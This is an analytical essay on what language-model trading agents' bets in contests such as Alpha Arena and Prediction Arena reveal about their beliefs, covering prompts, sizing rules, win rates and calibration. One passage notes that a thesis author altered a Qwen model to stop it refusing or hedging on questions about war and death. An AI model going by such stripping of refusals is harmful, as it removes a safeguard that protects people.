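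A model's beliefs about prices should respond to price evidence. A tester could check this by inverting the price history, so that every rise becomes a fall of the same size, and recalculating the indicators to match. Going short on a perpetual future is as easy as going long, so a model that trades on what the chart indicates should now go short about as often as it used to go long. If it keeps buying, it has either a habit of buying or a view of cryptocurrencies too firm for the chart to change. The tester could distinguish between the two by removing the coins' names.

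FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* attributes the models' poor trading to imitation of the average investor in their training text, who trades too much and has no edge. This could plausibly explain the overtrading, but it doesn't explain why models that presumably learned from much of the same text differ from one another consistently across runs.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that beliefs and habits can also influence trading together. Agents traded an asset whose underlying value was constant and public, and they forecast its price at the start of each period. Agents that expected the price to rise placed fewer sell orders, as they should if their forecasts guided their trading. But the price they had originally paid also affected their selling, even after the researchers controlled for the forecasts. The purchase price has no bearing on an asset's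 future price, so this part of the behaviour is a habit, which every model in the experiment had and human investors share. In Alpha Arena, the prompt listed the entry price and the running gain or loss for each position, so the models there had the information that would trigger the same habit.

A lasting belief should also produce the same choice when nothing has changed. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) replayed 416 situations from live trading to a range of leading models. They couldn't distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions, but some model families made much more stable choices than others. A model with unstable choices might easily have made a different trade with the same information.

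The models in Alpha Arena sometimes failed to follow their own plans. One of GPT-5's exit plans depended on an "EMA20 reclaim" (the price climbing back above a moving average), but the model was later unsure how to apply the phrase. In one of Nof1's tests, a smaller Qwen model bought at $4,463.70 and planned to sell after a 0.5% gain, but set its target only 0.3% above the purchase price. It later identified the mistake, hesitated and kept the position instead of taking the profit. Each call started afresh, so the model had to reconstruct its earlier plan from a few fields in the prompt. A position held for a day might therefore reflect the exit plan in the prompt more than a belief that lasted the day.

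### Season 1.5 and its four sets of instructions

Nof1 varied the instructions in Season 1.5, which ran from November 20 to December 3, 2025. The models now traded contracts that track the Nasdaq-100 index and the shares of large technology companies such as Nvidia and Tesla. Newer versions replaced some of the models, and two more joined: Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and an unnamed model that turned out to be Grok 4.20. Each of the eight received four separate accounts of $10,000, one for each set of instructions, as ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes:

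- New Baseline gave the models news, a memory and the ability to revise their own approach.
- Monk Mode stressed protecting capital and controlling risk.
- Situational Awareness showed each model its rivals' results and its own rank.
- Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade.

Six of the 32 accounts finished in profit, but all 32 together lost about a third of the $320,000, according to a 2026 Bloomberg report that ThinkAdvisor republished. Grok 4.20 seems to account for four of the six. AIgazine reports that Grok returned 34.6% under Situational Awareness and between 0.5% and 3.7% under each of the others.

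Some differences between the models from the first season reappeared. Azhang told Bloomberg that Claude tended to go long, Gemini readily went short and Qwen readily used a lot of leverage. A tendency that carries over from bitcoin to Nvidia shares is unlikely to come from a belief about either one. It could come from a general expectation that prices rise, or from habit.

How often a model traded was less consistent. Under Situational Awareness, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20 made 158, a ninefold difference under identical instructions. But Sina counted only 43 trades by Qwen in the entire first season, so it is hard to call frequent trading a trait of Qwen. The two counts may not be comparable, because an exchange can fill one order in many small pieces.

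*Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a school science-fair paper by Lu, has the most detailed comparison of one model under different instructions. Lu took profits and fees for seven of the models from a website that tracks Hyperliquid accounts. Some of the data are from after the season officially ended, and the paper's figures don't always agree with one another, so the numbers are best treated as approximate.

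| Model | Result, New Baseline | Result, Monk Mode | Fees, New Baseline | Fees, Monk Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | $966 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | $907 | $529 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | $1,299 | $582 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 | $1,305 | $1,923 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | $2,086 | $364 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | $2,114 | $1,830 |
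| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | $1,876 | $1,067 |

All seven models did better in Monk Mode, and six paid less in fees, with Claude's falling by more than 80%. If the instructions did not change Claude's view of the market, how much it traded depended heavily on something other than its credences. Anyone who inferred the strength of Claude's beliefs from its trading activity would have reached quite different conclusions from the two accounts.

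Totals like these can't show whether the instructions also changed what the models believed. An analyst would need to compare the direction of the trades to find out. An instruction to be careful is a reason to bet less on Nvidia, or not at all, but it isn't a reason to bet that Nvidia will fall. If Claude was long on Nvidia in one account and short in the other at the same minute, either the instructions changed its credence or its orders didn't express one. Sina reports that Nof1 archived the prompts, reasoning and orders publicly, so someone could check whether this happened.

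Even then, some of the disagreement between accounts would be due to chance. Each model traded only once under each set of instructions. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model on the same historical stock data, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Leverage of eight or nine times, which was typical in Season 1.5, could make such gaps much larger.

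Situational Awareness makes credences harder to infer for another reason: it changed the models' goal as well as their information. According to Lu, the models were told to aim for first place. A model in fifth place with two days left gains nothing from a safe 1% profit. It should make a risky bet that could put it in first, even if it expects to lose money on average, so we can't infer from the trade that the model expects a profit. Sina notes that nobody can tell whether Grok 4.20 traded so little because it had seen its rivals' results or because of market conditions.

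### Other contests and the wait for Season 2

Alpha Arena's results are typical. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests for AI models, according to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A winner in every contest isn't surprising, because if eight models each had an independent one-in-four chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 90% of the time. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, thinks most of these contests are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions.

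Barton and colleagues found a similar result in a larger dataset. They followed more than 500 agents that users had created to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid between June and August 2026. The agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a matched group of ordinary traders on the exchange, and showed no ability to predict the direction of prices. The company Recall ran 14 copies of language models in a real-money contest with a single asset. Recall's *In the Arena* concluded that the models weren't ready to trade unsupervised, though some had shown skill at detecting crashes.

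Nof1 acknowledges that its first season was short, had small samples and was influenced by the prompt's wording. It also found that the models' rankings changed between runs, and it warned before the season ended that early successes might be luck.

Season 2 could address some of this, but Sina reported that it had not begun as of November 27, 2026. SUI Group, a Nof1 investor, announced in May 2026 that Nof1 would develop its own models for the new season and give them web search and more time to reason. If Nof1's models replace the commercial ones, the new season won't show whether Claude still avoids going short or Qwen still reports the highest confidence.

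### Why asset trades reveal less than event contracts

A perpetual future never settles, so a long position in bitcoin isn't tied to a definite claim. "Bitcoin will rise" might refer to the next hour or the rest of the contest, and the price can rise over one and fall over the other. Without a definite claim and a date, an analyst can't compute a Brier score or check calibration.

A profit target and a stop-loss partly solve this, as they did for Claude's Bitcoin trade, but a model in Alpha Arena could close a position at any time, and closing it before the price reached either level left the bet undecided. In Nof1's trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro closed positions against its own plan more often than the other models did.

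The leverage on a trade does not measure a model's confidence, as Claude's Bitcoin trade shows. Claude put up about $3,300 at a leverage of 20 for a position worth about $67,000. It had enough cash to put up twice as much at a leverage of 10 and hold the same position, with the same gain or loss for every dollar change in Bitcoin's price. The main difference would have been the price at which the exchange would close the position by force. At a leverage of 20, that price was $103,972, less than 4% below the purchase price. The size of the position relative to the whole account, about 6.5 to 1 here, is a better guide to how much Claude was willing to risk.

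The result of a trade also depends on the path the price takes. Claude's stop was $1,665 below its purchase price. According to the data in its prompt, bitcoin had recently moved within a range of about $1,150 in a typical four-hour period. An ordinary afternoon's dip could therefore have closed the trade at a loss, even if bitcoin finished the week much higher. The trade tests only whether the price hits the stop first, and someone could think that would probably happen while being 80% sure of the higher finish.

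The implied probability also depends on how far away the exits are. Suppose fees are 0.1% of the position. If the target and the stop are each 5% away, the trade breaks even at a probability of 51%. If they are each 0.5% away, the break-even probability rises to 60%, because fees take a larger share of the gain. Qwen set the narrowest exits in the first season, so it needed to be right more often to cover its costs. Part of its unusually high confidence might therefore have been appropriate, if the score was a probability.

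An event contract on the same asset avoids most of these problems. Suppose Claude had paid 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin is above $111,000 at noon on October 31. A dip before then wouldn't have closed the position, and Claude could have lost at most 40 cents. If Claude meant to hold the contract to settlement, the purchase would imply a credence above 0.40 in a specific claim with a known settlement date.

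## Language models betting on real events

In Prediction Arena, an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, six language models bought contracts of this kind with real money, and no human could overrule their trades. Each model ran a $10,000 account on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, and xAI's Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.1 Fast. From February 9, they also bet real money on Polymarket.

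On Kalshi, Zhang and colleagues picked 29 series of contracts for the models in advance, on subjects such as the high temperature in New York, US inflation and the Oscars. On Polymarket, the models had to search the whole exchange for contracts worth betting on.

### From data to order

At the start of each turn, a program collected the latest bids, asking prices and settlement rules. It put these into the model's prompt, along with the account's cash and positions, the results of recent trades, and a list of losing patterns to avoid and winning ones to repeat. The model could then search the web and write notes.

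The prompt proposed a procedure for each trade. Suppose a contract pays out if tomorrow's high in New York is above 50 degrees, and Yes costs 60 cents plus a 2-cent fee. The model first decides whether to bet on the temperature or on a change in the price. If it chooses the temperature, it looks up forecasts, settles on a probability, say 70%, and checks that Yes is the side that pays out if the high is above 50. The expected profit is 70 − 62 = 8 cents per contract, and the model is supposed to trade only if this figure is positive. It then decides how many contracts to buy, reviews its other positions and writes the order. The program checks that the account has enough money and that the position stays within the 15% limit (because of which, as explained earlier, the size of the largest bets doesn't show how confident the model was). It then sends the order to Kalshi.

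On Kalshi, a trader closes a Yes position by buying No contracts. The exchange pairs each Yes with a No and pays $1 for the pair, so a model that bought Yes at 40 cents and later buys No at 45 cents makes 15 cents. A purchase of No might therefore mean that the model expects the event not to happen, or that it is only closing its Yes position. An analyst has to follow the whole position to tell which.

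The models also seem to have had fewer turns than planned. A turn every 15 to 45 minutes would give each model at least 1,824 turns in 57 days. Zhang and colleagues say they recorded each account's value after every turn, but they count only 5,444 records for the six models, or about 907 each, which is one every 90 minutes. Either the program was idle for much of the time or it didn't record every turn. If each model had about 907 turns, Claude made about one trade per turn and Grok 4.1 Fast made one every seven turns.

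### Losses on Kalshi

All six models lost money on Kalshi, and the five that traded on Polymarket lost a little there too.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Settled Kalshi positions won | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 127 | −0.42% |
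| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0 | 0.00% |

The Kalshi losses don't prove that the models' credences were less accurate than the market's prices. A model exactly as accurate as the price would also lose money, because it would pay fees and the spread, which was often 2 to 5 cents. The models in Prediction Arena couldn't leave an order waiting at a better price, so they had to accept existing offers. On Kalshi, traders who accept offers earn less on average than traders who make them.

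The settled bets were also mostly about the weather. Only five of the 29 series concerned it, but weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, because many of them settle within a day or so. The 2,916 Kalshi trades led to 700 settled positions, which are mostly evidence of what the models expected the weather to be over the next few days in a handful of American cities. Since anyone can look up a good weather forecast, these bets largely test whether a model can turn one into a probability better than other traders do.

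The 700 positions are not all independent tests, because one cold front can decide several contracts. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 days of correct predictions about the weather and financial markets. Five days later, several related positions lost together, and its account fell 9% in just over five hours.

### Why a win rate isn't calibration

The win rates in the table vary more than the returns do, but a win rate is a poor measure of how good a model's beliefs were unless the prices the model paid are also known. A trader who wins 30% of the time makes an average of 10 cents per contract when paying 20 cents each, but loses an average of 20 cents when paying 50.

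GLM lost the least money despite winning only 31% of its settled positions. Across the six models, the rank correlation between win rate and return is 0.66. About 9% of random orderings would do at least as well, so this is modest support for the paper's conclusion that accurate predictions were the main cause of success. (That conclusion rests mostly on a slightly different measure, whether the model's first purchase in each market turned out to be correct.)

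Grok 4.20 is an even clearer example. In an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, it won 55.2% of its settled positions and had a return of 10.9%. In the main test, it won 51.9% and had a return of −20.0%. The three-point difference in win rate can't account for most of the 31-point difference in return. In the earlier run, it gained an average of $63.89 when right and lost an average of only $3.23 when wrong, so the prices and sizes of its bets mattered far more than how often it won.

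Zhang and colleagues compare the 55.2% with a "random 50% baseline", but random bets win half the time only if they cost about 50 cents on average. If an exchange divides tomorrow's possible high temperatures into six equally likely ranges and sells a contract on each for about 17 cents, someone who buys one at random will win a sixth of the time and break even on average before fees. Grok 4.1 Fast's percentages fit 6 wins out of 39 settled positions, or about 15%, which would be an ordinary record if its contracts cost about 15 cents each but a terrible one if they cost 50.

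Settled positions are also an unrepresentative sample of a model's bets, because the models sold most of their positions early. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models tended to sell winners too soon and hold losers until settlement. A model that does this will have a low win rate at settlement even if its original purchases were good.

Even with prices, a win rate wouldn't measure calibration, which depends on the probabilities the model assigned. Suppose two models each buy a hundred contracts at 20 cents and win 30 of them, but one gave each contract a 30% chance of paying out and the other gave each 90%. They make the same trades and the same profit, but the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is far too confident.

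### What the logs could show

Zhang and colleagues leave calibration to future work, so Prediction Arena didn't measure how accurate the models' probabilities were. The future check they describe would compare the models' probabilities with market prices, which would measure agreement with the market rather than calibration.

The saved records contain most of what is needed to compare the models' probabilities with the market's. They include the models' full reasoning, searches and notes from every turn, and the models were prompted to calculate a probability before betting on an outcome. An analyst could extract that probability for each bet, pair it with the price and the result, and compare the Brier score of the model's probabilities with that of the market's prices on the same events. Contracts a model sold early could be included, because the exchange publishes the outcome whether or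 not the model still held the contract.

The reasoning would also help with the problem of resale, because it could show whether a model was betting on the outcome or on a change in the price. Researchers could then set aside the bets on price, which are weak evidence of the model's credence in the event. If the model's probabilities were guiding its remaining bets, it should have staked more when the gap between probability and price was larger.

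Scoring only the contracts that a model bought would make it look more overconfident than it is. Suppose the market correctly prices a hundred events at 50 cents, and a model gives half of them a probability of 60% and the other half 40%. It buys Yes on the first half and No on the second. By its own estimates, each bet has a 60% chance of winning, but it wins only half the time. Yet its average probability across all hundred events is 50%, which is correct. To separate overconfidence from this selection effect, the analyst also needs the model's probabilities for the contracts it did not buy.

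*From Forecasts to a Portfolio*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, is a useful record of a system's forecasts and the simulated bets based on them. In February 2026, the system estimated probabilities for 153 Kalshi markets, and a simple program picked 24 of them for a simulated portfolio. FutureSearch published all 153 forecasts, including those that led to no bet. For instance, the system gave the United States a 10% chance of taking control of any part of Greenland before 2027, when the market's price was 41%.

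The portfolio shows much less about the system's credences than the forecasts do, because the program aimed to put the same amount, $4,167, into every market where the forecast differed enough from the price. It bet that much against a US takeover of Greenland, where the forecast and the price differed by 31 points, and the same amount against James Talarico winning the Democratic nomination for a Senate seat in Texas, where they differed by 6.

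The published forecasts also contain a mistake that readers could find without waiting for the outcome. The system gave Talarico a 63% chance of the nomination and his rival Jasmine Crockett 47%, a total of 110%, although only one of them could win. The program then bought Yes on Crockett and No on Talarico, so two of its eight largest positions were nearly the same bet. With overlaps like this, a profit on 24 positions held for a month or two would be fairly weak evidence that the forecasts are useful, although FutureSearch says a profit would be strong evidence.

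### Two headline numbers from Polymarket

Zhang and colleagues highlight Grok 4.20's 71.4% win rate on Polymarket, the highest of any model on either exchange. Grok made only 18 trades there, so it had at most 18 settled positions, and its win rate must come from either 5 wins out of 7 or 10 out of 14. If the bets were independent, the 95% confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) is 36% to 92% in the first case and 45% to 88% in the second. Both intervals include Grok's 51.9% win rate on Kalshi. Grok also lost 1.85% of its money on Polymarket, even though it won most of its bets.

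The comparison between the exchanges has a bigger problem. According to the paper, the six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi between February 9 and March 9, and only 1.1% on Polymarket over the same four weeks. The Polymarket average matches the individual results, but the Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper:

- By February 14, the six Kalshi accounts had lost an average of 13.8%, which left $8,620 per model.
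- By March 9, they had lost an average of 24.0%, which left $7,605.
- From February 14 to March 9, the average account therefore shrank by about 12%.

The 22.6% loss looks more like a loss measured from the original $10,000 in January than one measured from February 9. For it to be the loss since February 9, the average account would have needed $9,826 on that date and then lost 12% in the five days to February 14. An average that high is very unlikely, because some of the accounts were already well down. Gemini's had been falling since the second day of the test, and Grok 4.1 Fast's had lost about 12% in two sessions on February 2 and 5. The loss over the four weeks was probably somewhat above 12%.

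There is a similar problem with GPT-5.2's largest fall from a peak, which the paper gives as 18.4% even though the account ended 20.5% below its starting balance of $10,000.

Even with the correction, the models lost much more on Kalshi than on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or met more favourable prices there. The models also made fewer trades on Polymarket, about 17 a day between them compared with 51 on Kalshi, and they couldn't lose money they kept in cash. Grok 4.1 Fast never placed a bet on Polymarket, which gave it the best return of the six models there.

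### Models that didn't bet

Like Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro sat out. It was one of four newer models that Zhang and colleagues briefly ran with simulated money in March, and it made no trades on Kalshi in three days. If trades are evidence of a model's credences, it would be useful to know what a lack of trades indicates about them.

The model might agree with the market. As in the 60-cent example, a model whose credence is close enough to the price should buy neither side. But for this to explain why a model buys nothing when offered dozens of contracts, turn after turn, its credences would have to be within a few cents of all the prices. That would be surprising unless it was taking its credences from the prices.

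Caution could produce the same record. A model might put an event at 70% and still decline to buy at 60 cents, because it treats its own estimate as unreliable or because the prompt has just mentioned past losses. A model might also try to bet and fail, for example by searching badly for markets, writing an order that the program can't read, or bidding less than any seller will accept.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made 76 trades on Polymarket during the same three days, so it could place orders and did not avoid betting in general. Rejected orders don't explain its inactivity on Kalshi either, because simulated trades went through whether or not a real seller existed. Something about the Kalshi task must have kept it from trading. Its probability estimates may have been close to the prices of the chosen contracts, or it may have failed to interpret the way the program presented them.

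Grok 4.1 Fast did the opposite, making 129 trades on Kalshi and none on Polymarket. It disagreed with Kalshi's prices often enough to lose almost a third of its money, so it seems unlikely to have agreed with every price on Polymarket, a much larger exchange. It more likely failed to find or complete a trade, because it had to find markets for itself and the exchange might have rejected its real-money orders. It may instead have been cautious.

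The models' written reasoning should largely show why they did not bet. If the price was 60 cents, a stated probability of 61% would suggest that the model agreed with the market, while 75% with no order would suggest caution. Repeated failed orders would show that the model had wanted to bet. Changing only the quoted price, as in the test described earlier, would also help. A model that had held back only because it agreed with the market should buy once it sees a price of 10 cents for a contract it considers 60% likely to pay out.

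### Bets since March 2026

Prediction Arena's results are already out of date as a measure of how well AI can forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its standard test. De Neufville has an interest here because he works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but others agree. In November, the blogger Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these forecasters are specialised systems, and he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

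Those contests score stated probabilities and involve no money. No one seems to have published a repeat of Prediction Arena with real accounts and models from the second half of 2026. So it is unclear whether better forecasts have led the models to place better bets, or whether a current model would still lose a quarter of its account betting on the weather.

A founder of Preseen told Alexander (2026), for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A founder of FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes them both, but neither claim comes with a record of trades. FutureSearch used simulated money for its Kalshi portfolio in February, so its results on prediction markets may not involve real bets.

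If Preseen's claim is true, luck is a poor explanation. A bettor with no edge gains nothing on average, so the chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2 million, or about one in 57,000. People who tried something similar and lost their $35 may not have reported it, but there would have to be tens of thousands of them for luck to be a likely explanation.

The growth doesn't require exceptionally accurate forecasts either. A bettor who buys at 50 cents, wins 60% of the time and stakes the full Kelly amount, a fifth of their money, grows it by about 2% per bet. About 540 such bets in a row, or two or three a day for seven months, would typically be enough. It would be harder to find people to take the other side of bets worth hundreds of thousands of dollars near the end. A program can also make money without better credences about events, by reacting to news faster than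 other traders or by buying from one impatient trader and selling to another. The trading record would help to show which of these methods produced the profit, which can't be determined from the final balance alone.

Other live betting is better documented but gives the model less control. Wang and colleagues ran their agent, Raven-Agent, on a Polymarket account that anyone can inspect, but the agent's fixed code, rather than the model, chooses and sizes the bets.

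AI agents will probably place many more bets. In September 2026, the investing app Public announced that its customers could have AI agents trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). But customers will give their agents different instructions, and some will use the market's prices only as a signal for other investments. Unless researchers can see the instructions and the agents' reasoning, they could learn less about a model's credences from a million of these trades than from the 2,916 in Prediction Arena.

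## How the surrounding program shapes the bet

On March 20, 2026, Raven-Agent, the Polymarket bot built by Wang and colleagues, scanned 1,544 markets and recommended bets in three of them. One was that oil would not reach $100 a barrel by the end of the month. The records of that bet show which parts came from the language model and which came from ordinary code.

The code removed markets with too little trading, unclear settlement rules or no usable price, leaving 92. A further selection left 12, and the program gathered settlement rules, news and traders' comments on them. The oil analysis started from the market's 65.4% chance that oil would reach $100. It subtracted 20 percentage points because only the official settlement price counts, 17 because the market's notes mentioned oil only at "70+", 10 because little time remained, and 0.4 because the comments were mostly jokes. This left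 an 18% chance, or an 82% chance that No would pay out.

A No contract cost 34.6 cents and the formula used an 82% probability of No, so the full Kelly bet was 72.5% of the account. The code set the proposed bet at a quarter of that, or $1,812 out of $10,000. Working back from the size of the bet would recover only the 82% that had gone into the formula.

Raven-Agent's code also chooses between forecasts. If p is the estimated probability, q the price and T the number of days until settlement (at least one), it ranks possible bets by

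(p/q − 1) × 30/T

which is the expected profit per dollar, scaled to a month. Suppose two contracts each cost 60 cents. The model gives one a 90% chance of paying out in 90 days, for a score of 0.17, and the other a 66% chance of paying out in three days, for a score of 1. The code prefers the second, although the model disagrees with the market far more about the first. It keeps at most four bets per round, so the lack of a bet doesn't show that the model agreed with the price.

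The code then checks each order against limits on single bets, combined bets on the same event, and the total amount at risk. It also sells any position that has lost more than a set share of its cost. In a trading record, such a sale looks as if the model's estimate changed, even if the model would still give the same probability.

Raven-Agent is a rule-run agent, in which the model supplies a probability and code handles most of the other steps. The agents in Prediction Arena and Alpha Arena were model-run, meaning the model decided what to buy and how much.

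| Decision | Prediction Arena on Kalshi (model-run) | Raven-Agent (rule-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Markets to consider | Researchers | Mostly code |
| Information | Program supplies prices, model searches the web | Program supplies prices and news |
| Probability | Model | Model, sometimes combined with the price |
| Whether to bet | Model | Code |
| Size | Model, up to a limit | Code |
| Early sale | Model | Code, if losses reach a limit |

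The roles of the model and the program overlap somewhat. Raven-Agent rejects bets when the model reports low confidence, so the model's output also affects whether a trade is made. One version of the forecasting step combines the model's estimate with the market price, so even the probability doesn't come from the model alone.

### The same forecasts under five trading rules

Because Raven-Agent keeps its forecasts separate from its trading rules, Wang and colleagues could change the rules without changing the forecasts. They used archived forecasts from the bot's live runs to calculate what five different rules would have earned, valuing unsettled bets at their latest market price.

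| Rule | Bets | Total staked | Return on stakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| The same bets, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 wherever the edge is above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on bets that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
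| Raven-Agent's checks and quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. But the archive covers only bets that the agent proposed, so it leaves out forecasts close to the market's price. As with the win rates on Kalshi, scoring only the bets makes a forecaster look worse than it is.

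Staking more on larger edges turned a loss of 10.7% into one of 55.5%, so the forecasts that disagreed most with the market must have done especially badly. Quarter-Kelly stakes also grow with the edge, but they made a profit. Raven-Agent's checks had removed 16 of the 58 bets, and those 16 together had lost about a quarter of the money staked on them. Kelly's formula also stakes more on expensive contracts. For an edge of 10 points, full Kelly stakes 11% of the account at a price of 10 cents and 50% at 80 cents, while the proportional rule stakes the same amount at both prices. Wang and colleagues didn't try proportional stakes on the 42 bets that passed the checks, so the replay can't show how much of the improvement came from the checks and how much from the staking rule.

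They call the results preliminary and the sample modest, and note that they didn't measure how much a better forecaster would help. Their intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat the bets as independent when several can depend on the same oil price or political crisis. When they added 90 bets from an earlier version of the bot, at $10 each, the combined return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. The live account had made $53.92 on 20 predictions.

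Even with these doubts, the replay shows that a profit or loss reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Someone who saw only the accounts might judge one forecaster skilled and another hopeless when both had made the same forecasts.

### Funded bots that follow rules

Rule-based agents from the crypto project Olas have bet on the prediction market Omen since 2023, according to Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026). As Olas' *Omenstrat* explains, the trading agent buys its forecasts from other programs that use AI tools to analyse news and data. The default prompt in the setup guide, *omenstrat-quickstart*, includes the question, the two possible answers and an instruction to give the probability of each, but not the market's price.

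The trader normally picks a forecasting tool by its past accuracy, but about one time in ten it picks at random to keep learning which tools work. Two bets from the same account may therefore be based on forecasts by different models.

By default, the trader bets a fixed amount, so it stakes the same on a forecast of 65% as on one of 95%. Owners can switch to Kelly sizing, for which the guide suggests a minimum edge of 3 points and a maximum bet of 2 xDAI, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar. With 100 xDAI in the account and a price of 60 cents, full Kelly sizing gives a bet of 7.5 xDAI at the minimum edge, before fees and any effect of the bet on the price. The limit cuts this and every larger bet at that price to 2 xDAI, so for an account of this size the Kelly option is also a fixed bet in practice.

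In February 2026, Olas launched a similar agent, Polystrat, on Polymarket. Olas' *Polystrat or OpenClaw* (2026) describes a "balanced" strategy, which bets the same amount however confident the agent is, and a "risky" one based on the Kelly criterion. The risky strategy is the default, according to Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026), but owners can also give instructions in plain language. An outsider who doesn't know which option the owner chose can't tell whether a bet's size depends on the forecast.

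These agents also have a reason to trade that is unrelated to their forecasts. *The Prediction Agent Economy* explains that owners who lock up enough of the project's token can earn rewards if their agents are active every day, which keeps the agents trading before they are reliably profitable. By default, the Omen trader stops once it has met its activity target. The number of bets it makes is therefore a poor measure of how often it disagrees with the market.

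The published record consists mostly of trade counts and selected successes. Olas (2026) reports nearly 14,700 Polystrat trades across 1,750 markets. Digital Today relays a claim by Valory, the company behind the software, that some single trades returned 376%, which is the return on any winning contract bought for 21 cents. It also reports that more than 37% of people using AI agents on Polymarket were in profit, compared with 7% to 13% of human traders. None of these figures shows whether the Olas agents made money as a group.

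### Bets on a probability nobody estimated

Agha's (2026) undergraduate thesis, *Algorithmic Trading in Idiosyncratic-Payoff Markets*, gives a much fuller account of a funded bot. It describes a system of about 500 trading agents that share one language model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Agha altered the model to stop it from refusing to answer, because the original often declined or hedged on questions about war and death.

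The system doesn't bet on the model's probability as stated. It first corrects the number using the model's past errors. If the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, the correction is

corrected log-odds = 0.877 × stated log-odds + 1.621

The correction changes a stated probability of 20% to 60%. If Yes costs 40 cents, the model's own number favours No, but the corrected number favours Yes. The correction made forecasts of later events more accurate, lowering the Brier score from 0.259 to 0.211, which is a good reason to bet on the corrected number. But anyone who inferred a probability from the bet would get a figure that the model never gave.

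Other parts of the system also affect the bet. An agent with a short trading history bases its Kelly fraction mostly on the average across all agents. A separate statistical program can reject a trade based on 41 measurements of the market, and another can close a trade early.

In April 2026, Agha ran the system with real money in 65 accounts. It lost about $1,220 on 1,791 settled trades. Purchases of No made $311, while 517 purchases of Yes lost $1,531. For 300 of the Yes purchases, the recorded probability was exactly 0.5, which Agha describes as the default when the model doesn't commit to an estimate. The code treated the 0.5 as a real forecast. Most of the Yes contracts were long shots costing about 7 cents, so the code calculated an edge of 43 points and bet heavily. Those 300 trades lost $1,494.

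An outsider would have concluded that the model gave these long shots about an even chance, but the model had given no estimate. The published correction is further evidence of this. It would have turned an estimate of 50% into about 84%, so the recorded 0.5 must have bypassed the correction or been entered after it.

Agha fixed the fault on April 20, and another that had mixed up the model's probability and the market's price in some orders. But 8 of the next 59 purchases of Yes still used the default.

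The same default complicates the thesis's main finding that simulated trades made more money when the probability was further from the price. About a fifth of the 113,346 trades used the default of 0.5. Across the full sample, the estimated effect falls from $245 to $16 once Agha controls for how far the price was from 50 cents. Among trades where the model gave an estimate, the effect is still $142, which is better evidence that the model's probabilities contained useful information.

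### Wording that changes a trade

In a model-run agent, the prompt can affect every step from reading the data to choosing how much to bet. During Alpha Arena's development, Nof1 found that seemingly trivial changes in wording had large effects.

Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them as oldest to newest, even though the prompt stated the order. A model that makes this mistake would read a coin's rise from $100 to $110 as a fall from $110 to $100. If it then shorts the coin because it expects the fall to continue, an observer who assumes it read the prices correctly would think it expected a reversal. Nof1 fixed the error by listing the oldest price first.

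The prompts also used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same balance. Some models guessed the meaning correctly, but others became indecisive until Nof1 clarified the terms. The trading record would have been the same whether a model held back because it was unsure how much it could spend or because it saw nothing worth buying.

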